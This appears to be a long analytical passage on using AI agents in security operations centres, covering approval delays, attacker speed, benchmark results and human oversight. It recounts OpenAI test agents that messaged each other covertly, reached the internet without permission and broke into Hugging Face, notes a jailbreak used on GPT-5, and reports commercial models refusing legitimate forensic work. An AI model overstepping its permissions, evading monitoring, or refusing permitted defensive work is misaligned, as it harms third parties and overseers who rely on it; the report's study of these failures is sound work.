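The agencies also recommend putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. An agent that waits for approval loses only time in most office work, but in a SOC the delay may also let an intruder copy more data, so acting can be the cautious choice. Small, reversible steps come closest to limiting both the risk of acting and the risk of waiting.

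*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with the use of AI in cyber defence, which is one of its three focus areas. NIST, the American standards institute, published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and invited comments until 30 January 2026. Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, a law firm's commentary, note that the draft highlights human oversight as necessary for meeting legal and regulatory duties.

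Oversight of this kind requires a record of who decided what. Help Net Security reports that Elastic's new agents have three levels of autonomy: Manual, Assisted and Supervised. When an analyst approves an action, it runs with the analyst's privileges, and the platform records it as the analyst's decision. The organisation can then see who approved the action, but the record may exaggerate the analyst's part in the decision. If an agent chose the evidence and the action, and the analyst had 20 seconds to review them, the record should show that.

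*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. A system that requires human approval counts as having it only if the approval log shows that people seriously consider the system's proposals. The paper also proposes recording who is responsible for the model, the software around it and the infrastructure it runs on, so that an organisation knows which supplier to call after a failure.

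When an agent acts alone, whoever approved the policy is responsible. If the agent disables the clerk's account and she turns out to be on holiday, the manager who put account suspension on the agent's list, not the analyst on call, should answer for whether the evidence supported it. Each permission therefore needs a named owner who can explain its scope, the tests behind it and the reason for its threshold. A contract may make the vendor pay for a defect, but the organisation is still responsible for choosing what the agent could do.

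### Taking authority back

One objection to graduated authority is that a SOC will expand an agent's authority more readily than reduce it. Brockman's stages all lead towards more autonomy. Each month without a reported incident looks like evidence that the agent is reliable, even though the agent may have closed alerts about real attacks that nobody has noticed. Meanwhile, analysts lose practice on the cases they no longer see, and managers spend the money for their salaries elsewhere.

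Suppose a SOC with 100 alerts a day lets agents close 70 of them. At 45 minutes an alert, this saves more than 52 hours of work a day, and the company cuts the team from ten people to five. If the agents then prove unreliable, analysts would need 75 hours a day to handle the full queue, and five people can provide about 28. The SOC could formally withdraw the agents' permission, but more than half of its alerts would then go unread.

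Supporters can reply that a SOC can set the terms for withdrawing a permission when it grants it. The permission could expire after 90 days unless its owner renews it with new evidence. It could also lapse when the vendor changes the model, when an important log source fails, or when a sample of closed alerts contains too many errors. The formula from Mohsin and colleagues can also reduce autonomy, because a worse record lowers trust. Checking 5 per cent of the 70 closed alerts would take less than three hours a day and would keep analysts in practice.

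This reply is stronger for containment than for closure. Containment decisions are few enough that a SOC could return them to people overnight, but returning thousands of alert closures would require analysts the SOC may no longer employ. Before letting agents close a large share of its queue, a SOC should decide who would take over the work and keep those people on staff or under contract.

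## Are attacks too fast for human approval?

Under the cost rule, whether an agent should act at once depends on D, the damage an intruder does while the agent waits for a person's approval. D depends largely on how fast intruders move.

### How fast intruders move

Security companies usually measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time between the first access and the first move to another system. An intruder on one laptop is a small problem, but one who has reached the servers may force the SOC to shut down half the company. CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. It also said intruders were 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

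The 29-minute figure is a mean, which a few intruders who waited for hours would raise, so more than half may have moved sooner. The 27-second figure is a single case from a whole year, so it is a poor guide to a typical attack.

The average breakout time excludes the defenders' best results, because an intruder whom the SOC stops on the first machine never breaks out. It also excludes intruders who have no reason to move to another machine, such as one who only wants to read the clerk's invoices. These intruders can do harm sooner than the average breakout time. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access.

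Breakout time also starts before the SOC receives an alert. The intruder signed in to the clerk's account at 3:10 a.m. and the alert reached the agent at 3:23, so 13 of the 29 minutes had passed before the agent or an analyst could respond.

Reports of a 2026 SANS conference session give much shorter times. According to TechRadar, presenters went from first access to full control of a network's accounts and computers in less than a minute. Claw Times (2026), a minor news site, reports eight minutes. SANS's own summary of the session reports the argument that organisations must speed up every stage of patching, but that doesn't establish how long the demonstration took. Neither figure is a safe basis for policy, because the accounts differ so much and even the correct figure would describe a rehearsed attack on a network the presenters had chosen.

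SANS Institute's *SEC536* course page also claims that AI attack workflows run 47 times faster than human operators. Elsewhere, SANS explains that the figure comes from its own analysis of research by MIT, Horizon3 and CrowdStrike, and that it covers only two stages of an attack: gaining more powerful permissions and moving to other systems. Suppose an intruder spends 48 hours finding a way in and one hour spreading. Spreading 47 times faster would cut the attack from 49 hours to 48 hours and about a minute. Although this barely shortens the attack, it removes almost all of the hour in which the SOC would probably have responded.

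Defenders can speed up too. The same course page describes how Rob T. Lee of SANS connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a set of forensic tools. The agent analysed a computer's drive and memory in 14 minutes, work that normally takes three days. This was also a demonstration, and forensic analysis usually starts after the damage is done.

### Tests with nobody defending

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far an AI attacker can get without human help. For these tests, experts build simulated networks called cyber ranges, with weaknesses arranged into a chain of steps that begins when the attacker first gains access. In a post on its results, AISI described rapid advances in models' hacking ability up to February 2026, and more recent jumps with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

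According to the same post, the simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model could therefore try hundreds of noisy approaches without anyone disabling its account. The tests are good evidence that models are getting better at intrusions, but they are little help in judging whether a working SOC would have ten minutes for approval.

### Where the minutes go

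To see how much approval matters, suppose a SOC takes the following time over an alert about a stolen account:

| Step | People do everything | Agent investigates, person approves | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Waiting in the queue | 25 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| Investigation | 20 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Approval | 10 min | 10 min | 0 min |
| Execution | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
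| Total | 58 min | 14 min | 4 min |

These times are invented, and the people in the first column are fairly quick. Prophet's respondents reported a similar typical wait but took more than twice as long to investigate.

When people do everything, approval takes ten of the 58 minutes, or 17 per cent. When an agent clears the queue and investigates in a minute, the total falls to 14 minutes and approval takes 71 per cent of it. Approval therefore starts to look like the main problem in SOCs that already use agents, even though the agent has saved 44 minutes.

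How much the last ten minutes are worth depends on how many intruders break out during them. A rough model can give an idea. Assume that an intruder who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any minute, and that the average is 29 minutes. If containment takes t minutes from the first access, the share of intruders that the SOC stops in time is:

```
share stopped in time = e^(−t / 29)
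```

| Arrangement | Minutes to containment | Stopped before breakout |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 58 | 14% |
| Agent investigates, person approves in 10 minutes | 14 | 62% |
| Agent investigates, person approves in 2 minutes | 6 | 81% |
| Agent acts alone | 4 | 87% |
| Agent investigates, approver wakes up after 5 hours | 304 | Almost none |

Real breakout times probably include more very fast and very slow cases than this curve does, so the percentages are only illustrative, but the gains are likely to rank in the same order. Letting an agent investigate, which most supporters of human approval already accept, raises the share by 48 percentage points. Removing approval adds another 25 points, but a SOC could get 19 of those by cutting approval time to two minutes.

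Supporters of approval therefore have a good answer during working hours, but their position requires somebody with the authority to approve containment to be awake at all hours. The agent must also present its evidence so that this person can judge it in two minutes. A night-shift analyst who must first wake a manager is not enough.

The case for letting an agent act at once is strongest when nobody with the authority to approve its actions is available. But even an agent acting alone can be too slow. In the intrusion where data theft began within four minutes, it would have finished at about the time the theft started. It could not stop a 27-second breakout, because detection alone takes two minutes. Only controls that work before any alert can stop intruders that fast, such as a second sign-in check that is hard to fake or a network that blocks most connections between machines.

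Under graduated authority, the agent could end the suspicious sessions at minute four and give a person until minute fourteen to decide whether to isolate the server.

### The weekend intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was at the time, so it faced the same problem as any SOC under attack by machines.

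Hugging Face published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the recorded activity began at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and ended at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions. They spent the first two days largely on preparation and searching, then took 7,677 actions, or 44 per cent of the total, on Saturday. At that day's average rate of more than five a minute, they could have taken about 50 more actions during a ten-minute wait for approval.

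OpenAI calculates in its technical report on the incident that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The attack ended nearly two days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face's intrusion detection system uses a language model to triage security records and separate real signals from daily noise. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits this system with noticing the attack by connecting several signals. But according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of security, including the log platform, produced signals that nobody put together while the attack was running, and the system did not raise the alerts' severity as it should have.

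The two accounts are compatible if the connection came late. The disclosure does not say when the first alert fired or when a person first read one. The best clue is that Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the right person did not receive such a page on Saturday.

The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were trying to pass. OpenAI reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal services. A malicious intruder could have used the same 13 hours to destroy data or demand a ransom.

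### How agents read 17,000 events

To clean up, Hugging Face had to find out which credentials the attackers had accessed. If it missed one, the attackers could use it to get back in. A person reading the log at one minute per action would have needed more than 290 hours, or about 37 eight-hour shifts.

Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved, extracted signs of the attack that other defenders could search for, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. While stopping the intrusion, its team also recovered some of the attackers' logs from an external machine the attackers had used as a base, and matched them with its own records.

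The agents also had to decode what they read because, according to noze, the attackers had scrambled their data. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Decoding the data with the attackers' key revealed the rest.

Hugging Face describes this as matching the adversary's speed. That is a fair description of the analysis, but the log included events from the attack's last day, so most of the benefit came in recovery. With fast forensic work, a company learns sooner what it has lost, but this does not help much if nobody has noticed that an attack is under way.

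### Why commercial models refused the work

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models accessed over the internet. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze.

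The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. It adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly address this problem through programmes that give selected organisations access to their most capable models for security work, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's programme. These programmes help organisations that apply in advance, but a team that discovers the problem during an incident cannot wait for approval. Running a large model locally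 takes expensive hardware, so smaller companies may depend on approved access or on a security provider that has it.

The refusals matter for live response too. An agent running on a commercial model may handle thousands of routine alerts and then stop when it meets actual attack code. In the invented case above, the alert would go back in the queue and the one-minute investigation would take 20 minutes again. Before relying on an agent's speed, a SOC should test whether it finishes investigating recorded attacks with the malicious commands left in. If the agent refuses, the software around it should hand the case to a person at once and never treat the missing verdict as benign.

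### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had much more time than Hugging Face. In late May, one of its internal teams saw agents passing messages to one another through a shared internal system and some of them reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

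After the shared system failed on 4 July, another alert led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July. The responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise, took the system offline and revoked credentials. However, the leaders of detection and response did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day and first ran code at Hugging Face on 11 July.

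Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI soon contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. The technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of internal credentials, and responders began stopping the tests. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them, but it had already replaced two in response to the intrusion. By the time of that exchange on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

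OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using lessons from this incident. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it tests models this capable with tools.

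### Which delay cost the most

Faster approval would have saved the least time. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's August account mentions a containment step that waited for human approval. A ten-minute wait would also have been little more than 1 per cent of the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems.

Fewer handovers would probably have saved OpenAI the most time. One team saw the agents' messages in late May, about six weeks before the breach, but the people who led the response in July did not understand the importance of those messages. A shared log of what agents and people did could have shown the May observation beside the July alert, though somebody would still have had to recognise the pattern.

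The alert of 27 June is the best argument for automatic action. A person looked into it, knew which test was responsible and let it run. A rule that paused any test caught scanning the network would have stopped this one two weeks before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. A mistaken pause would only have delayed the test, so pausing makes sense even when a real problem is unlikely. Other agents might have caused the same trouble in a later test, but somebody would have had to explain the scan before restarting.

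It is less certain that automatic containment would have helped Hugging Face. Software that acted only on severe alerts would have done nothing while these alerts were rated too low. An agent that investigated every alert, whatever its severity, might have connected the signals on Saturday evening. If it had then cut off the affected servers within an hour, the intruders would have lost most of their 13 hours. This would have interrupted a service for processing datasets, which would have been worth it, but the agent would have needed to reach the correct verdict as well as have permission to act.

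One incident doesn't show how much time other SOCs have. These agents spent days searching before they got in, while the intruder in Salivio's example was stealing data within four minutes. SANS drew a similar lesson from its debrief on an AI-run attack of about 20,000 commands. The defenders mostly used the standard playbook, but faster and on a larger scale than most teams have practised.

OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Thirty minutes would be too long for a SOC whose intruders take an average of 29 minutes to break out, but the SOC could apply the same principle with a shorter limit by having its agent propose a containment step and carry it out unless a person objected within five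 minutes.

In the invented case, containment would then take at most nine minutes, and the SOC would stop about 73 per cent of intruders in time, based on the rough model. A sleeping approver would delay containment by five minutes instead of five hours. For reversible steps such as suspending an ordinary employee's account, this may be the best compromise between asking first and acting at once. It should not apply to wiping a laptop or disconnecting a patient monitor, because an unanswered message does not show that anyone agreed.

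## How often do agents reach the right verdict?

An agent that can contain an attack within four minutes helps only if its verdict is right. Vendors usually report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct. When real attacks are rare, accuracy is a poor guide to how many an agent catches.

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 20 come from real attacks. Its agent escalates 95 per cent of those 20 and wrongly escalates 5 per cent of the 9,980 harmless alerts.

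| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| Closed | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |

The agent is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 alerts, an accuracy of 95 per cent, but fewer than 4 per cent of the alerts it escalates are real attacks. A program that closed every alert unread would miss all 20 real attacks and still be right about the other 9,980 alerts, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent.

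Precision and recall describe the agent better. Recall is the share of real attacks that are escalated, which is 95 per cent (19 of 20) for the agent and zero for the program that closes everything. Precision is the share of escalations that are real attacks, which is 3.7 per cent (19 of 518) for the agent.

The agent could still be useful for triage, since people would read 518 alerts instead of 10,000 and miss one attack. It would be much less suitable for containment. Under the cost rule, isolating a laptop is worthwhile once the chance of a real attack exceeds about 4 per cent, and the average escalation here has a slightly lower chance than that. For half of its escalations to be real attacks, the agent could wrongly escalate only 19 harmless alerts, or 0.19 per cent of them.

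### ALERT-BENCH and its five methods

The experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, in which agents readily dismissed alerts after searches returned no results, is also the most detailed public test of verdicts. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, dates from October 2026 and runs on Wazuh, an open-source log platform. An agent receives one alert and must search for all other evidence.

The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's work on the same 1,247 alerts, with the same tools and model (GPT-4.1). The last row of the table shows AIDA, their own team of agents. The counts are calculated from the rates in the paper.

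| Method | How it works | Attacks missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three tool calls, then a verdict | 91 | 1 | 0.74 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 116 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 115 | 65 | 0.55 |
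| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions | 158 | 69 | 0.37 |
| AIDA | Separate agents investigate, challenge and decide | 7 | 12 | 0.96 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five methods, did best and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Direct-Prompt was wrong about only 92 alerts in total, an accuracy of 92.6 per cent, but it still missed four in ten attacks.

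### Why investigations fail

Other methods besides ReAct also treated empty searches as a sign of safety. When searches found nothing, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts. Such cases account for 211 of the 602 attacks missed across all five methods.

Searching more often made this worse. When at least one search returned something, Direct-Prompt escalated 72 per cent of attack alerts and ReAct 70 per cent, so the two judged evidence about equally well. But ReAct ended up with no records much more often than Direct-Prompt. ReAct escalated 86.5 per cent of attack alerts when every search returned something, and 11.9 per cent when two searches returned nothing.

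A SOC could easily overlook this habit because closing an alert after an empty search is usually right. Investigations that found no records also led to 937 correct closures of harmless alerts, and almost all the mistakes involved real attacks.

Reviewing the verdict without new evidence did not help either. Self-Refine changed many more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and most of the new errors were false alarms. Chain-of-Verification instead led to more missed attacks, with the number caught falling from 121 to 67. Overall, it corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong.

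Agents also struggle to get every part of a longer investigation right. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used the SIABench benchmark to test 11 models on 25 real attack scenarios from training sites for security analysts, with about nine questions on each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly in an average case but got everything right in only eight of the 25. GPT-5 answered 81 per cent correctly and fully solved five.

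The most common cause of failure was that later questions depended on earlier ones. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from a recording of network traffic could not answer questions about what the PDF did. Faulty commands were the second most common cause. Older models also invented evidence or repeated the same command until they ran out of turns.

The newer models rarely gave up. GPT-5 abandoned fewer than 1 per cent of the questions and answered 15 per cent wrongly. This persistence has a drawback, because an agent that gives up hands the case to a person, whereas a wrong answer can be mistaken for a completed investigation.

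### What AIDA's result rests on

AIDA escalated 218 of the 225 attack alerts, including 23 of the 26 that all five other methods had missed. It made an average of 4.8 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

One alert concerned a successful sign-in to a mail server. The Strategist found seven sign-ins to the same account within three minutes and proposed a verdict of malicious with 95 per cent confidence. The Adversary pointed out that none had failed or come from outside the company, which would fit a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert. In the main test, it overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly clearing an alert as harmless.

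When Tsegai and colleagues ran the Strategist alone on a sample of 300 alerts, it caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full team, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. However, it raised five false alarms, while the team raised one. The arguing between agents therefore reduced false alarms, but most of the gain in attacks caught seems to have come from something else.

The Strategist's written instructions probably explain much of this. The Strategist is told that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, that an empty search does not show an alert to be harmless, and that the requested web path or the name of the attacker's tool may be the only sign of scanning. In Jewitt's small test at Elastic, explicit instructions also mattered more than teamwork.

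Those instructions suit this benchmark particularly well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning against a web server. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator powers. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a SOC would much rather miss a scan than an alert of that kind. Three of AIDA's seven misses differed from harmless records only in the time and a process number, so they may have been unavoidable.

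AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks in a second set of recordings, which included password cracking and data theft as well as scanning, and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless alerts. This is somewhat reassuring, but the logs come from the same family of datasets as the first set, so the design still needs a test on a working company's alerts.

Results also depended heavily on the model. AIDA did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as it did with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Qwen3.5 9B, AIDA's F1 was 0.10. With Gemma4 31B, it caught every attack but raised about 31 false alarms.

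### A fixed workflow with room for choice

A SOC can also get better verdicts by limiting what the model has to decide. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a workflow that always starts with the same overview of the network alerts. The model then picks up to four ready-made queries, may write one of its own, and chooses keywords for a text search. A separate call to the model summarises the results, and another either gives the verdict or calls for one more round of investigation.

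The test used one invented alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour", and two half-hour stretches of logs from the same web server. One stretch covered an attack that included password guessing, and the other covered a quiet period. Each of four models investigated each stretch 100 times.

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: benign | Attack: uncertain | Quiet: malicious | Quiet: benign | Quiet: uncertain |
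|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 85 | 14 |

Models that received only the alert and the overview never detected the attack. The paper's text describes those runs as wrongly judged benign, but its results table lists 264 of the 400 as uncertain. The workflow therefore mainly turned uncertain verdicts into correct ones, which is useful but less dramatic than correcting hundreds of false verdicts.

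GPT-5-mini's results show why a SOC needs to test agents on both attacks and quiet periods. The model recognised the attack every time but never cleared the quiet period. In a queue where nearly every alert is harmless, it would pass nearly all of them to a human analyst.

The repeated runs are good evidence of consistency, because the same model usually gave the same answer on the same logs. They provide little evidence about other attacks, since all 800 investigations covered the same two half-hour periods.

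### What other benchmarks measure

SIABench also includes a triage test of 135 alerts. Each alert comes with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the model has to interpret the evidence but not find it. GPT-5 was right about 98 of 100 alerts in a set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events.

On the other 35 alerts, GPT-5 scored 97.1 per cent. Only five of these were attacks, and each of the four models, including GPT-5, missed one. DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 85.7 per cent on this set, the same as a program would get by closing all 35 alerts without reading them. GPT-5 refused to complete some of the scenarios until Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules. Hugging Face's investigators had met similar refusals in a real emergency.

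*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can connect evidence across many logs. It uses eight attacks staged on a fictional company and 589 questions, which a model answers by querying 57 tables. A question might give one alert and ask which account or address links it to another. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the last clue before the solution, and less for earlier clues.

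Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest published average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2 per cent for GPT-5 in October 2025, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.293. Because the scoring gives partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 fully solved fewer than 61 per cent of the questions.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests models on multiple-choice questions rather than on judging alerts. In the malware test, models read records of what malicious programs did in a test environment, and answered 23 to 34 per cent of the questions correctly. On questions about threat reports, they got 43 to 53 per cent right. Several options can be correct, and one missing or extra choice makes the whole answer wrong, which lowers the scores. Every program in the malware test was malicious, so that test cannot measure false alarms.

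The lowest scores come from threat hunting, where there is no alert to start from. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows records and asked for the exact times of malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8 per cent of these events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in each of 13 categories of attacker behaviour. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold in five categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

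Leaving aside CyberSOCEval, which is marked strictly, models do best when somebody has already gathered the evidence and worst when they have to decide where to look. The tests use different models and scoring, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The pattern fits the failures in ALERT-BENCH, where agents judged records fairly well once they had found them.

Newer models have since replaced all the ones behind these scores. GPT-4o scored less than half as high as Claude Opus 4.5 on ExCyTIn-Bench, so the published figures probably understate how well the best models of December 2026 could perform in a SOC.

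### A perfect score on six alerts

Some tests are too small to support any conclusion about accuracy. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, built a prototype triage agent and compared it with fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. Both had perfect precision, but the agent had a recall of 1.00 and the rules had 0.75.

A recall of 0.75 on six alerts means that four were real and the rules caught three, so the systems differ by one alert. An agent that catches half of all attacks would still catch all four about once in every 16 tries. It is fair for the survey to present its prototypes as demonstrations of feasibility, but six alerts are too few to establish its other conclusion, that such triage can reduce missed detections without losing precision.

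### How vendors' figures compare

Vendors report much higher figures than those from most laboratory tests. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* reports 95 per cent agreement between a security company's AI and its most senior analysts on 1,000 real investigations. TechIntelPro's *Simbian benchmark finds frontier LLMs fail at cyber defense* reports that the vendor Simbian has reached 95 per cent accuracy in customers' systems, although every model failed the company's own benchmark. Intezer reports 98 per cent and Elastic 92 per cent.

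These claims may well be true. Simbian credits the software around the model, and AIDA and the Oslo workflow show that such software can greatly improve verdicts. A vendor's product may also have access to a customer's staff records and past cases, which the laboratory agents lacked.

Systems with high accuracy can differ widely in recall. In ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt classified 92.6 per cent of alerts correctly but missed 40 per cent of attacks, while AIDA classified 98.5 per cent correctly and missed 3 per cent. A buyer therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone what share of attacks a product misses.

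Separate rates for attacks and harmless alerts are far more useful, because a SOC can apply them to its own mix of alerts. The table applies several published rates to the 10,000 alerts and 20 attacks in the opening example. These calculations assume the rates would hold there and that Intezer's product would escalate every harmless alert it misjudged.

| System | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
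|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the opening example | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| Direct-Prompt | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| AIDA | Fewer than 1 | 117 | 14% |
| Intezer's product, 2024 rates | 1 | 230 | 8% |

AIDA behaves the same here as in the benchmark, but its precision falls from 95 per cent to 14 per cent because attacks made up 18 per cent of the benchmark's alerts and only 0.2 per cent of these. Direct-Prompt's precision is uncertain because its false-alarm rate is based on a single alert, but its caution clearly causes it to miss eight attacks.

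### Agreement is not correctness

Agreement with analysts is a natural measure for a vendor, because the analysts' verdicts already exist and the correct verdict is often unknown. Like accuracy, it can be high when most cases are harmless, even if the agent misses many attacks. Suppose analysts and an agent each call 50 of 1,000 cases malicious, and they agree on 950 cases, or 95 per cent. The 50 disagreements must then divide equally between cases that only the analysts called malicious and cases that only the agent did, so the agent has cleared 25 of the 50 cases that the analysts considered attacks.

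An agent that flagged all 50 of the analysts' cases and 50 more could also score 95 per cent. Anthropic's account does not give the direction of the disagreements or say how many of eSentire's 1,000 investigations involved real attacks. It also uses "accuracy" and "alignment" for the same result.

Like Elastic's measure, agreement with analysts rewards an agent for making the same mistakes they do. If analysts are right 90 per cent of the time, an agent that was always right would agree with them in only 90 per cent of cases, while one that matched all their verdicts, including the wrong ones, would score 100 per cent.

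Swimlane recommends independent judging, which is most informative when somebody then investigates the disagreements. Cases where the agent was right and the analyst wrong are particularly useful, because a simple agreement score counts them as the agent's errors.

### Why missed attacks are hard to count

A SOC can measure an agent's precision from its ordinary work, because a person opens each escalated alert and finds out whether it is a false alarm. To measure recall, the SOC also has to search the closed alerts for attacks it doesn't know about.

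Random checks of closed alerts rarely find a missed attack. At 100 alerts a day, the 10,000 alerts in the opening example cover 100 days, and one of the 9,482 closed alerts is a missed attack. If analysts rechecked a random 5 per cent of closures, they would open a missed attack about once every five and a half years, and they would still have to recognise it. Such checks are good at exposing an agent that has started closing large numbers of alerts about real attacks, but they cannot distinguish a recall of 95 per cent from one of 85 per cent.

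Planting attacks is a much quicker way to measure recall. A testing team carries out known attacks on the company's own systems, and the SOC counts how many of the resulting alerts the agent escalates. If it escalates all of 59 independent attacks, the SOC can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's recall on attacks of that kind is at least 95 per cent. One attack that sets off 59 alerts would not be enough, because the agent could recognise them all by the same clue.

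The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. For other kinds, a SOC has to learn from intrusions discovered by other means, such as a customer's complaint or a warning from another company. It can then search the log platform for earlier alerts on the same accounts and machines and see which ones the agent closed. This provides real examples of missed attacks but not a miss rate, because nobody knows how many other intrusions remain undiscovered.

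## Do human supervisors catch the agents' mistakes?

Analysts may accept an agent's verdict when it is wrong, even if the agent makes them faster and more accurate on average. This matters if a SOC cannot count the attacks its agents miss and hopes its analysts will notice them. Most studies measure only average performance, so they provide little evidence about the cases where the agent is wrong.

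### Analysts work faster with an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, tested Dropzone AI's agent in a study that Dropzone supported. *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent finished 45 to 61 per cent faster and were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate than those without it. In July and August 2025, according to the Alliance's press release (2025), researchers randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two simulated alerts with or without the agent. One alert was about Amazon cloud storage and the other was about failed sign-ins to Microsoft accounts. The Alliance's own staff analysed the results, and it says Dropzone had no influence on them.

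The accuracy gains are in percentage points. In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97 per cent of those using the agent correctly decided whether the storage alert needed further action, compared with 68 per cent of those without it. For the sign-in alert, the figures were 85 and 63 per cent. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) instead reports 86 and 81 per cent for the group without the agent, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The Alliance's figures are probably right, because they match its headline gains.

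The Alliance does not report deliberately giving anyone wrong advice. Virtualization Review treats the two groups' similar confidence in their findings as a sign that the agent's users did not rely on it too much. But an analyst who follows a wrong verdict may feel as confident as one who has worked out the right answer.

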